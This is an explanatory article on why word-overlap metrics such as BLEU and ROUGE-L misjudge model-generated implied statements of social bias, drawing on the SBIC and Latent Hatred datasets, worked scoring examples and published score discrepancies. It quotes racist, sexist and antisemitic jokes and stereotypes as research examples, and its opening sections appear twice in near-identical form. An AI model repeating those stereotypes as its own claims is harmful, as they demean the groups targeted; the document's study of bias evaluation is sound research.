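# Why word-overlap metrics misjudge generated statements of social bias, and when human annotation is needed

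## Generated statements of social bias and their reference sentences

The post "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" contains no slur and makes no open claim about women, yet most people infer from it that women are less qualified. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) built a research task around such inferences. They use the term "implied statement" for a short sentence that spells out a post's unstated stereotype. They trained language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce new text, to write implied statements for posts the models had not seen.

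Having people judge every sentence a model generates is slow, so researchers have often collected reference sentences that people wrote for the same posts and used a program to count how many words the model's sentence shares with them. This is a reasonable shortcut when a correct answer has only a few possible wordings, but a stereotype can be worded in many ways, and changing one word ("more" to "less") can reverse its meaning.

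Implied statements have a simple, fixed form in which a group is followed by something it supposedly is or does. Sap and colleagues give the template "women are ADJ", where ADJ is any adjective. Writing such a statement is not an endorsement of it. An accurate implied statement for a hateful post is itself hateful, so checking whether the statement sounds offensive does not show whether it is accurate. A polite output such as "this post is about hiring policy" fails because it leaves out the bias the post implies.

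### What a yes/no label leaves out

Most earlier work on hateful posts trained a classifier to return a yes-or-no toxicity label. Even a perfect classifier would return the same "yes" for the hiring post, which implies that women are less qualified, and for a joke that an all-Muslim film was a "box office bomb", which implies that Muslims are terrorists. Sap and colleagues point out that classifiers can also learn to associate dialect with toxicity and so discriminate against minority groups. A moderator who sees only a "yes" can't tell a real stereotype from that sort of false alarm.

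Highlighting the offending words is one remedy, but it works only when a post contains them. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, note that in implicit hate the evidence may not lie in the exact words of the post, and that researchers have used free-text implied statements there instead. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, propose two uses for these statements. Moderators could see why a system flagged a post and how serious it is, and platforms could show users the implied meaning of their posts before publication, in the hope that some reconsider. Platforms also have a legal reason to explain their decisions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users clear and specific information whenever they remove or restrict content. An implied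 statement alone would not satisfy that duty, but it is hard to see how a platform could give a specific reason for removing the hiring post without writing something like one.

The best evidence on whether such explanations help is indirect. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each, a third with no explanation, a third with the text of the relevant policy rule, and a third with tags on the parts of the post that named the target and the abuse. The tags cut decision time by 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no loss of accuracy, and 84% of the moderators preferred them. The policy text made no measurable difference. The experiment did not test implied statements, so the result applies to them only by analogy. Still, it suggests that an explanation must be about the particular post to be worth showing, which is a harder standard to meet than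 being true of hateful posts in general.

### Two datasets of implied statements

Most work on the task rests on two collections of posts.

Sap and colleagues released the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) with their paper. Its 44,671 posts come from Reddit (mostly forums for deliberately offensive jokes), existing Twitter datasets, and hate communities such as Stormfront and Gab. Three crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, annotated each post. Each worker first answered whether the post could offend anyone, whether its author meant to offend, and whether it had sexual content. Only workers who thought the post could offend someone went on to decide whether it was about a social group (the target group).

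## Generated statements of social bias and their reference sentences

The post "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" contains no slur and makes no open claim about women, yet most people who hear it infer that women are less qualified. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) built a research task around such inferences. They call each one an implied statement, a short sentence that spells out the stereotype a post conveys without saying it. They trained language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text, to write implied statements for posts the models had not seen.

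Having people judge every sentence a model generates is slow, so researchers have often collected sentences that people wrote for the same posts and used a program to count how many words the model's sentence shares with them. This shortcut is reasonable when a correct answer has only a few possible wordings. But a stereotype can be worded in many ways, and swapping one word ("more" for "less") can reverse its meaning.

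Implied statements have a fixed, simple form that names a group and says what it supposedly is or does. Sap and colleagues give the template "women are ADJ", where ADJ can be any adjective. Writing such a statement does not mean endorsing it. An accurate implied statement for a hateful post is usually offensive itself, so checking whether it sounds offensive tells an evaluator little. A model that instead generates an inoffensive sentence, such as "this post is about hiring policy", has failed to state what the post implies.

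### What a yes/no label leaves out

Most earlier work on hateful posts used classifiers trained to return a yes-or-no toxicity label. The hiring post implies that women are less qualified, and a joke that an all-Muslim film was a "box office bomb" implies that Muslims are terrorists, but a perfect classifier would return the same "yes" for both. Sap and colleagues point out that real classifiers can also learn to associate dialect with toxicity and so discriminate against minority groups. A moderator who sees only a "yes" can't tell this kind of false alarm from a real stereotype.

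Highlighting offending words helps only when a post contains them. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, note that the evidence of implicit hate may not lie in a post's exact words, and that researchers have used free-text implied statements instead. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, propose two uses for these statements. Moderators could see why a system flagged a post and how serious it is, and a platform could show users the implied meaning of their post before publishing it, in the hope that some reconsider. Platforms also have a legal reason to write such statements. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act obliges hosting services to give users clear and specific information whenever they remove or restrict content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An implied statement alone would not meet that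 obligation, but it is hard to see how a platform could give a specific reason for removing the hiring post without writing something like one.

The evidence on whether such explanations help is indirect. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each, a third with no explanation, a third with the relevant policy rule, and a third with tags on the parts of the post that named the target and the abuse. The tags cut decision time by 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no loss of accuracy, and 84% of the moderators preferred them. The policy text made no measurable difference. The experiment did not include implied statements, so the result applies to them only by analogy. Still, it suggests that an explanation has to be about the particular post to be worth showing, which is a harder standard than being true of hateful posts in general.

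### Two datasets of implied statements

Most work on the task uses two collections of posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), released by Sap and colleagues, contains 44,671 posts from Reddit (mostly forums for deliberately offensive jokes), existing Twitter datasets, and hate communities such as Stormfront and Gab. Three crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, annotated each post. They first answered whether the post could offend anyone, whether its author meant to offend, and whether it had sexual content. Only workers who thought the post could offend were asked whether it was about a social group, known as the target group. For each group they named, they wrote two to four stereotypes in their own words.

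The SBIC instructions were to use simple phrases and not to copy from the post, so workers largely chose the wording of their statements themselves. Workers were also supposed to write things that US society, usually wrongly, associates with the group, which invites familiar stereotypes as well as the specific point of the post. A worker who saw only one implication still had to write a second. The workers all lived in the US or Canada, and 82% were white, so the corpus records what a particular set of readers inferred.

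SBIC's reference statements are varied, with 34,333 distinct pairs of a group and a stereotype across 1,414 groups, or about 24 per group on average. Even a single post can have reference statements that are not paraphrases of one another. For a joke about Black people "shooting up" more than drugs, the corpus lists "do drugs", "kill people" and "commit shootings". Each reflects a different part of the joke, and a model that generated any one of them could reasonably be considered correct.

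Latent Hatred, the dataset of ElSherief and colleagues, is smaller and deliberately harder. They collected tweets from the most-followed accounts of US hate groups, removed those with openly hateful vocabulary, and had annotators identify the hateful tweets among the rest. They then added more tweets and some posts from other corpora, including SBIC, to get more examples of the rarer kinds of implicit hate. This gave 6,346 implicitly hateful messages, all of which they call tweets. For each message, two annotators each wrote a target group and an implied statement. The statements follow a template similar to SBIC's, with the group first, then a verb such as "are", "do" or "commit", then the rest.

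Only 1,133 of the 6,346 belong to the category of stereotypes and misinformation. The others are threats, incitement, irony, claims of inferiority and white grievance, and the annotators had to write statements of the same form for all of them. For the tweet "white revolution is the only solution", an annotator wrote that white people are superior to other races, while the model generated the statement that non-white people are inferior. The two sentences describe different groups, though most readers would say that they express the same idea.

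Both datasets are several years old, but their implied statements are still in use. Hu and Lee's *HateXScore* (2026) includes *Latent Hatred* as one of its six test sets. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) uses the implied statements to train better hate-speech classifiers.

### Three tasks with different supplies of references

A generated statement is a model's output for a post. An evaluator compares it with a reference, which is a sentence that a person wrote for the same post. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, observe that human judgement enters the evaluation of generated text either as a score or as a reference. People who write references, unlike those who score, usually have not read the generated statement and can only anticipate what a good answer might look like.

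Comparing generated statements with reference sentences works best when the task is to explain a post, as in SBIC and Latent Hatred. The answers are short and follow a template, and every post about a group has at least a couple of references.

Counterspeech challenges a hateful post with a reply instead of removing it. Reference replies exist, but they cover few of the possible good replies. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) uses the CSEval benchmark, which has 4,318 human-written replies to 2,223 hateful messages, just under two per message. A good reply might correct a false claim, ask a question, denounce the post or answer it with warmth, and two replies that take different approaches may share almost no words. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) acknowledges that one hateful post has multiple valid replies but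 still reports word-overlap scores, alongside other measures. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) also compares generated replies with reference replies, and adds human ratings.

A human-written reference is not necessarily good. In the part of CSEval that Alali and colleagues analyse, experts rated the human replies on a three-point scale for whether someone could post them without editing, and gave 693 of the 1,386 replies the lowest mark. The experts may have been severe, but a model that closely imitated these references would still often have produced something the same experts would reject.

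In free continuation and conversation, a model writes a story, finishes a text or talks with a user, and its output may or may not show bias. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) argues for studying this kind of output because most real use of language models is unconstrained. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) extends bias evaluation to conversations of several turns. Such output usually has no reference, and it is not obvious what one would be. *Speak Your Mind* (2025) therefore has a language model rate each continuation from the prompt and the continuation alone, on questions such as whether the speaker comes across as capable or helpless.

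In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) show why a reference story would not help much. They had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or gender, and left the model to choose the rest. They then tested statistically which attributes appeared together more often than their overall rates would predict, and asked 247 people whether these associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. All 23 models tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts. A reader could not identify this bias from a single story about a non-binary painter, because it exists only in the pattern across thousands of stories. Comparing the stories one by one with human-written ones would therefore miss it.

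### What would make a generated statement correct?

A score for a generated statement needs to be both valid and reliable, and it can be one without the other. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent judgements of the same item agree. Chehbouni and colleagues link systematic error to lower validity and random error to lower reliability. A program that counts shared words is perfectly reliable in the sense that it gives the same number every time it runs on the same sentences, but this consistency does not show whether the number tracks the quality of the statement. Human raters can consider what a sentence means, but they do not always agree about it.

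Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that validity is hard to check for measures of abstract concepts because nobody can look up the true answer. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. Before counting such text, researchers must decide which groups to include and what counts as demeaning, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease. Two careful teams may decide differently. Wallach and colleagues add that a measure valid for one purpose may not be valid for another, so a score that works for comparing two versions of a model might be a poor basis for deciding what to show a moderator.

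An implied statement can be correct in several senses. It may agree with what the annotators wrote, or it may be something the post really does imply, whether or not an annotator thought of it. A stricter standard is that it captures the specific point of the post. The rating guideline in *Tox-BART* (2024), a paper on generating explanations of implicit hate, separates these. For a post that links Black people to crime, "this is a racial stereotype" counts as coherent because it fits the post, but it is less specific than a sentence that mentions the crime. The guideline rates similarity to the reference separately.

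The candidates differ in practice. In one SBIC post, a joke, a Black pupil throws a paper ball at the bin and misses, and the teacher tells him he is "a disgrace to your race". The references are mostly about Black people being good at basketball. The model of Sap and colleagues wrote "black people are trash". This statement names the right group, follows the right template and has a plausible link to the word "disgrace", but it misses the joke. Sap and colleagues class it as a generic stereotype that the post does not imply. Here the references were right and the model was wrong, but the reverse can happen. Hu and Lee argue that a well-reasoned explanation sometimes conflicts with a dataset's label because the label is doubtful, and the same could be true of a reference. Their measure uses no reference explanations. Among other things, it checks whether an explanation names a protected group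 and quotes words that affect the model's verdict. These requirements are sensible, but an explanation could meet them and still attribute the wrong stereotype to the group.

The bias a post implies can depend on who says it and to whom. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) gives the example "your English is very good". It can imply that non-white people are not native speakers when a white man says it to a non-white colleague, but it is a compliment when a language teacher says it to a student. Annotators who see only the text have to imagine a speaker and a listener, and two annotators may imagine different ones. Their references will then differ, and a generated statement that matches neither may be correct for a third speaker and listener.

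## How BLEU and ROUGE score a generated statement

BLEU and ROUGE are overlap metrics, which score a text by the words it shares with one or more references. Researchers who study biased text borrowed BLEU from machine translation, where Papineni and colleagues introduced it in 2002, and ROUGE from summarization, where Lin introduced it in 2004. A text that copies its reference normally gets 1, and a text with no words in common gets 0. Many papers multiply the score by 100, so 0.522 appears as 52.2.

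### BLEU

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The sentence "police kill the gunman" contains four single words, three pairs ("police kill", "kill the", "the gunman"), two runs of three words and one run of four. For each length, BLEU computes a precision, which is the fraction of n-grams in the generated text that also occur in the reference.

Plain precision can easily give a bad translation a high score. If a translation program outputs "the" seven times and the reference is "the cat is on the mat", every output word occurs in the reference, so the precision is 7/7. Papineni and colleagues therefore clip the counts, limiting the count for each n-gram to the most times it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice here, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

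BLEU then combines the precisions for the different lengths with a geometric mean. It multiplies them and takes the square root if there are two, or the fourth root if there are four. Because the precisions are multiplied, a single zero makes the result zero.

The last step corrects for length. A program could get high precision by outputting only the one or two words it is surest of, so BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty (BP). The penalty is 1, and so has no effect, when the generated text is at least as long as the reference. When it is shorter, BP = e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the generated text. A two-word output with a four-word reference keeps only 37% of its score. With p₁ to p₄ as the clipped precisions for runs of one to four words, the two common versions are:

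BLEU-2 = BP × (p₁ × p₂)^(1/2)

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

### A four-word sentence worked through

*ORANGE* (Lin and Och, 2004), a paper on testing translation metrics, uses "police killed the gunman" as a reference and "police kill the gunman" as the sentence to score.

| Run length | In the generated sentence | Also in the reference | Precision | Precision with add-one smoothing |
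|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 words | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/4 |
| 3 words | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The two sentences are equally long, so the brevity penalty is 1. BLEU-2 is the square root of (3/4 × 1/3), which is 0.50. BLEU-4 is zero because every run of three or four words contains the changed verb.

Papineni and colleagues built BLEU to score whole test sets. It adds up the matches over all the sentences before it divides, so a sentence that would score zero on its own because of one wrong verb ending has little effect on the overall score. Suppose the test set contains that sentence and one other, which copies its four-word reference exactly. The pooled precisions are then 7/8, 4/6, 2/4 and 1/2, and BLEU-4 for the pair is 0.62. If an evaluator instead scores each sentence separately and averages the results, the score is 0.50, because the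 first sentence gets zero and the second gets 1.

Smoothing is the usual remedy for single sentences. Lin and Och add one to the number of matches and to the total for every run longer than one word, which gives the last column of the table. The smoothed BLEU-4 is 0.50, which happens to equal the unsmoothed BLEU-2. But on very short texts, the added counts can make up much of the score. A four-word sentence that shares one word with its four-word reference gets 0.32 on smoothed BLEU-4 and zero on unsmoothed BLEU-2. Implied statements are about this short, and two about the same target group will often share at least the group's name.

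### ROUGE-L

ROUGE is a family of metrics, and papers on implied statements mostly use ROUGE-L. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the two police sentences, this is "police … the gunman", three words. Dividing three by the length of the reference gives the recall, 3/4, and dividing it by the length of the generated sentence gives the precision, also 3/4. ROUGE-L usually combines them as an F1 score:

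F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-L scores a sentence by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference in the same order, even if other words come between them. Lin and Och use the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" shares three of the four words in order, so it gets 0.75. "The gunman kill police" shares only "the gunman" in order, so it gets 0.50. BLEU-2 gives both sentences 0.50 because each shares three words and one pair of adjacent words with the reference, even though the gunman does the killing in the second.

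ROUGE-L also avoids the problem of zeros, since it doesn't require a run of matching words of a fixed length. To compare metrics on single sentences, Lin and Och took 872 Chinese sentences, had a translation system produce 1,024 alternative translations of each, and mixed in human translations. They assumed that people translate better than the system did, so a good metric should rank the human translations near the top. ROUGE-L did better than smoothed BLEU-4, ranking the human translations 211th on average compared with 237th. But both metrics typically scored roughly 200 machine translations above a human one, which is a reason to doubt their scores for single sentences.

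### Settings that change the score

An evaluator has to make several choices before computing either metric, and each can move the score without any change in the generated text.

A BLEU score depends on the longest n-gram counted. The police sentence scores 0.50 on BLEU-2 and zero on unsmoothed BLEU-4. Sap and colleagues specify BLEU-2 for their scores on SBIC, but later papers on the task often just write "BLEU". There is some reason to prefer shorter n-grams. In Lin and Och's comparison of eight translation systems, BLEU with single words only correlated better than BLEU-4 with ratings of adequacy, or how much of the meaning a translation conveys (0.86 against 0.77). BLEU-4 correlated better with ratings of fluency (0.86 against 0.81). Adequacy matters more than fluency for an implied statement, although eight systems are too few to settle the question.

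ROUGE programs can often also reduce words to their stems, which turns "killed" into "kill". With that option on, the police sentence matches its reference perfectly, and its ROUGE-L rises from 0.75 to 1.

The largest differences come from how the evaluator combines several references. Suppose a second person wrote "officers kill the attacker". The generated sentence shares two words and one pair with it, for a BLEU-2 of 0.41. The evaluator can now report:

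- the average over the two references, 0.45
- the maximum, 0.50
- a pooled score, 0.82, in which an n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in either reference.

Papineni and colleagues used pooling to define BLEU for several references. Pooling gives the highest score here because it counts "kill the" from one reference and "the gunman" from the other as matches, although the sentence is not very close to either.

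ElSherief and colleagues report both average and maximum scores for Latent Hatred, where each post has two references. Their best model was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with beam search, which explores several possible sentences in parallel before choosing one. It scored 58.9 BLEU averaged over the references and 75.3 by the maximum. The corresponding ROUGE-L scores were 48.3 and 65.9. Taking the maximum added 14 to 17 BLEU points for all six versions they tested, whereas replacing the original GPT with GPT-2 under beam search added only 1.1 points to the average. The six versions ranked the same either way. The choice between average and maximum therefore does little harm in comparisons within that paper, but it can easily mislead someone who compares scores from different papers.

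The maximum score across references also depends on how many references there are, since an extra one can raise it but never lower it. Sridhar and Yang (2022) took this maximum when they tested models on SBIC and Latent Hatred in *Explaining Toxic Text via Knowledge Enhanced Text Generation*. Their SBIC test posts had an average of 3.72 annotations each. They used a single reference per post for Latent Hatred, and they suggest that this is why nearly every model scored lower on it.

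### Posts that imply no stereotype

Many SBIC posts have no implied statement, because they are harmless or because they insult an individual and not a group. The correct output for such a post is empty. But the formulas for BLEU and ROUGE-L divide by the number of words in the text, so both scores are undefined when the output and the reference are empty. Whoever writes the evaluation program has to choose a rule for scoring these cases.

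The rule for scoring a blank output against a blank reference can affect the overall score more than the choice of model. Suppose 40 of 100 posts have an empty reference, and a model correctly generates nothing for those 40 and averages 0.50 on the other 60. Its overall score is 0.70 if a matching pair of blanks counts as 1, 0.30 if it counts as 0, and 0.50 if the evaluator drops those posts.

Sridhar and Yang show that blank references are common in SBIC. They examined 200 development posts by hand and found 46 for which GPT-2 had written a stereotype but the reference was an empty string, so at least 23% of the sample had a blank reference. In this manual check, they counted an empty output for such a post as correct, but they do not say how their BLEU and ROUGE-L programs scored such outputs. *Tox-BART*, which also uses SBIC, mentions its "empty rows" but gives no scoring rule either,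 so only the evaluation code could show how these cases were scored.

One result in *Tox-BART* suggests how the paper scored blank outputs. GPT-2 scores 62.72 on SBIC by both BLEU and ROUGE-L. The two formulas measure different things, so they would rarely agree to the second decimal over 4,705 posts unless nearly every output scored exactly 1 or exactly 0 on both. A model that left almost every output blank would produce this pattern if a blank output matching a blank reference counted as 1 and about 63% of posts had at least one blank reference. Several deliberately weakened versions of the paper's own system also have BLEU and ROUGE-L scores between 62.8 and 63.2. This explanation is an inference, and the paper does not report it. If it is right, and Sridhar and Yang scored blanks in the same way, a model that left every output blank would have beaten one of their baselines by about 12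 points.

### Published scores on the two datasets

That baseline was BART, a language model that reads one text and writes another. The table shows the BART and GPT-2 scores from the four papers, multiplied by 100. Each team fine-tuned the models on the dataset before testing them.

| Dataset | Source | Model | References | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Sap and colleagues | GPT-2 | all, method of combining not stated | 52.2 | 46.5 |
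| SBIC | Sridhar and Yang | GPT-2 | maximum | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| SBIC | *Tox-BART* | GPT-2 | maximum | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| SBIC | Sridhar and Yang | BART | maximum | 50.5 | 47.6 |
| SBIC | *Tox-BART* | BART | maximum | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Latent Hatred | ElSherief and colleagues | GPT-2 | average of two | 58.9 | 48.3 |
| Latent Hatred | ElSherief and colleagues | GPT-2 | maximum of two | 75.3 | 65.9 |
| Latent Hatred | *Tox-BART* | GPT-2 | one | 30.9 | 22.0 |
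| Latent Hatred | Sridhar and Yang | BART | one | 46.0 | 32.3 |
| Latent Hatred | *Tox-BART* | BART | one | 38.4 | 17.7 |

The two BART scores on SBIC are the hardest to reconcile. Both papers take the maximum over references and use 4,705 test posts, but their scores are almost 22 points apart. Model size doesn't explain the gap, at least not in the expected direction, because *Tox-BART* gets the higher score with the smaller base version of BART. Sridhar and Yang report 406 million parameters for their BART models, which is the size of the large version.

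The gap matters because it reverses a research finding. Sridhar and Yang's MixGen system supplies BART with outside knowledge about social groups, and its BLEU of 69.6 looks like a large improvement on the baseline of 50.5. *Tox-BART* reran two of MixGen's components and got 72.1 and 68.4, within four points of the original results. But its plain BART scored 72.2, so the added knowledge brought no improvement. *Tox-BART* suggests that hardware or random seeds may account for the differences in the MixGen results. Those seem unlikely to move a baseline by 22 points, and a different treatment of blank outputs is at least as plausible.

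On Latent Hatred, GPT-2 scores 58.9 in one paper and 30.9 in another. The number of references can't explain the difference, because averaging over two references, unlike taking the maximum, gives no advantage over having one. ElSherief and colleagues generated three candidates for each post and kept the highest-scoring one. It is unclear from their description whether they chose by model probability or by BLEU, and choosing by BLEU would inflate the result. Different smoothing could also contribute. Every BLEU score in the table is at least as high as the ROUGE-L score beside it, whereas the police sentence, like most short sentences with a word or two changed, scores higher on ROUGE-L than on BLEU. Smoothing that gives credit for missing n-grams would raise BLEU in this way, as would pooling the references where there are several.

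BLEU and ROUGE do not always agree on which model is better. In *Tox-BART*, BART beats GPT-2 on Latent Hatred by more than seven points of BLEU but loses by more than four points of ROUGE-L. Sap and colleagues found a larger conflict when they scored how well GPT-2 named the target group. On the development set, choosing words at random in proportion to their probability gave a better BLEU than always choosing the most probable word (83.2 against 74.2), but a far worse ROUGE-L (33.7 against 64.6). They also tried a correction that makes the model's answers about a post consistent with one another. For implied statements, it lowered BLEU slightly and raised ROUGE-L on the development set, but did the reverse on the test set. Differences of a point or two in these tables are not worth interpreting.

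### Why researchers adopted the metrics

The metrics require little computation and are repeatable. Once a dataset has references, researchers can score thousands of outputs after every small change to a model.

Precedent also explains much of the use of these metrics. Sap and colleagues cite earlier work on generating commonsense inferences as their reason for using automated metrics. ElSherief and colleagues followed the work on social bias, and chose BLEU because it is standard in translation and ROUGE because researchers use it for summaries. Sridhar and Yang cite the example of Sap and colleagues as one reason for not using human evaluation. They add that the generated stereotypes are very short, that they analysed some errors by hand, and that they wanted to expose fewer annotators to harmful text. They still list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

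Sap and colleagues warn that small differences in automated metrics sometimes correlate only weakly with human judgement, so they examined a selection of outputs by hand. ElSherief and colleagues suspect that their scores are too low, because a model can express the same idea as the reference in different words. Later papers repeated the metrics more often than the warnings, and the counterspeech paper *Counter with Evidence!* still reported overlap scores in 2026, alongside other measures.

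## When two differently worded statements express the same bias

Implied statements are so short that changing a single word often changes the group being accused or the accusation itself. To judge whether a generated statement matches its reference, an evaluator has to know which differences in wording change the claim.

### What has to match

A generated statement and its reference express the same bias if they agree on the target group, the attribute and the polarity. The attribute is the quality or behaviour the statement assigns to the group. Polarity is whether the statement affirms or denies the attribute, or gives the group more or less of it. The post also has to imply the generated statement. "Women are bad drivers" is a well-known stereotype, but a post about not lowering standards to hire more women doesn't imply it.

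Suppose the reference for that post is "women are less qualified". The table shows how nine other sentences relate to it, with their unsmoothed BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L scores.

| Generated statement | Relation to the reference | Same bias? | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| women are less competent | paraphrase | yes | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| female candidates do not meet the standard | paraphrase | yes | 0 | 0 |
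| women are inferior | generalisation | partly | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| women lack the necessary skills | entails the reference | yes, but narrower | 0 | 0.22 |
| men are more qualified | mirror image | arguable | 0 | 0.50 |
| women are not less qualified | negation | no | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| women are more qualified | opposite polarity | no | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| men are less qualified | change of target | no | 0.71 | 0.75 |
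| women are less violent | change of attribute | no | 0.71 | 0.75 |

"Women are less competent" shares three of its four words and two of its three word pairs with the reference, so its BLEU-2 is the square root of (3/4 × 2/3), or 0.71. "Men are less qualified" has as many matches and the same score, although it disparages men. "Women are more qualified" scores 0.50 only because the changed word is in the middle of the sentence and breaks two pairs instead of one. ROUGE-L gives all three sentences 0.75 because it doesn't count word pairs.

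"Female candidates do not meet the standard" is probably the closest of the nine statements to what the post implies, yet it scores zero on both metrics. The negation has the highest ROUGE-L in the table because it contains all the words of the reference in order, with "not" added.

Some of these relations leave room for judgement. A generalisation keeps the group but makes a broader claim. "Women are inferior" is hostile in the same way as the reference, but a moderator could not learn from it that the post was about ability at work. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and this often holds in one direction only. If women lack the necessary skills, they are less qualified, but they could also be less qualified because they lack experience. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has detected any bias could accept both statements. One who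 plans to show the output to moderators might reject the generalisation.

A mirror-image claim swaps the groups and reverses the direction of the comparison, so "men are more qualified than women" and "women are less qualified than men" are true in the same circumstances. Readers may still take different things from them, because the sentences treat different groups as the standard of comparison. Chestnut and Markman (2018) tested this with statements of equality in *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*. They gave American adults a short summary of real research that found no gender difference in mathematics, then asked which gender had more natural ability or needed less effort. When the summary said that girls do as well as boys, 71% chose boys. When it said that boys do as well as girls, 32% chose boys. Among people who read no summary, 67% chose boys.

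"Girls do as well as boys at math" and "boys do as well as girls at math" contain the same eight words and score 0.76 against each other on BLEU-2. People can miss the difference too. When Chestnut and Markman asked directly, participants judged that such sentences favoured neither gender. The experiments did not cover statements that one group is better than another, so they don't settle whether "men are more qualified" should count as a match, but they give evaluators a good reason to decide that before scoring begins.

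### Posts with more implications than references

One of the jokes in SBIC is that a rainbow is perfect because it has no black in it. The reference is "black people are worth less". Three of the systems Sridhar and Yang tested wrote "black people are inferior", which the researchers marked as correct. A fourth wrote "black people are criminals", which they marked as wrong, since the joke has nothing to do with crime. Both outputs share "black people are" with the reference and are one word shorter, so both get a BLEU-2 of 0.55.

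The sentence about criminals fits another joke in the same set, which asks what a white man can say that a Black man can't, and answers "thanks officer" and "hey dad". The references for this joke are that Black people are criminals and that Black fathers are absent from their children's lives. Sridhar and Yang accept "black people are criminals", but consider "black men abandon their kids" the most accurate of the four outputs. That output shares no two consecutive words with either reference and gets a BLEU-2 of zero, while "black people are criminals" gets 0.50.

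Two references rarely cover everything a joke like this implies. In *ToXCL*, a paper on detecting and explaining implicit toxic speech, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2024) note that a post can have several correct explanations that do not overlap. The number of valid implications has no obvious limit, since readers can describe the same insult narrowly or broadly and notice different parts of it.

Even competent writers who explain the same text can share few words. *HateMirage* (Kasu, Biradar and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,530 hateful comments based on debunked rumours, with explanations of each written by GPT-4. Trained annotators also explained 500 of the comments. The ROUGE-L between the two sets of explanations was 0.63 for the target group, 0.35 for the commenter's intent and 0.20 for the implication, which in this dataset means the comment's likely effect on society. Yet when two annotators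 rated GPT-4's explanations of 100 comments on a five-point scale, they mostly gave the implications between 3 and 4. Some of the low overlap must reflect real faults, because the implications also had the lowest ratings of the three. Still, the raters thought better of the implications than a ROUGE-L of 0.20 would suggest.

A model can get a respectable score without understanding the post. It only needs to identify the group, which the post often names, and complete the usual template with something derogatory. The wrong answer to the rainbow joke got more than half of the maximum score from the words "black people are" alone.

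### What the error analyses found

Sap and colleagues found this pattern when they read a selection of their model's outputs. The model tended to produce very generic stereotypes about the right group instead of implications of the particular post. For a post about Hamas winning an election in Gaza, it generated "muslims are terrorists", while the references describe Muslims as authoritarian and Islam as promoting controlling governments. The output scores 0.58 on BLEU-2 because it shares the words "muslims are" with one reference, "muslims are authoritarians".

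The model did better when the stereotype used words close to those of the post. For a post insulting fat women, it wrote "fat people are ugly", which Sap and colleagues count as correct. That statement's BLEU-2 score is zero, but it would have been 0.43 if the model had written "folks" instead of "people", because two of the references begin "fat folks are". The model also missed subtler bias. It identified no target group in a post complaining about all-female casts, for which annotators had written the stereotype that women aren't good actors.

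Sridhar and Yang counted such errors more systematically. For the 200 SBIC development posts that they checked by hand, they classified the outputs of six systems. Two are GPT and GPT-2. The other four are versions of BART with additional knowledge:

- Expert uses signals from classifiers trained on the annotators' labels.
- Explicit uses facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge.
- Implicit first learns from sentences that another language model wrote about the target group.
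- MixGen combines the outputs of the other three kinds.

| Result for 200 posts | GPT | GPT-2 | Expert | Explicit | Implicit | MixGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 106 | 99 | 110 | 122 | 130 | 137 |
| Stereotype where the reference is blank | 45 | 46 | 37 | 44 | 30 | 24 |
| Blank where the reference has a stereotype | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong target group | 13 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
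| Right group, wrong or overly general stereotype | 28 | 37 | 41 | 24 | 27 | 27 |
| BLEU on the whole development set, × 100 | 59.7 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 65.0 | 68.3 | 69.2 |

In every system, choosing the right group but giving it a wrong or overly general stereotype was at least twice as common as choosing the wrong group. Overlap metrics penalise this error least, because the group's name and the verb usually match the reference.

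Many of these mistakes seemed to come from a single trigger word in the post. Expert wrote a faulty stereotype of this kind in 33 of the 200 cases. Sridhar and Yang describe a joke about Jews and money for which a model wrote "jews were killed in the holocaust". The statement is historically true and names the right group, but it has nothing to do with the joke.

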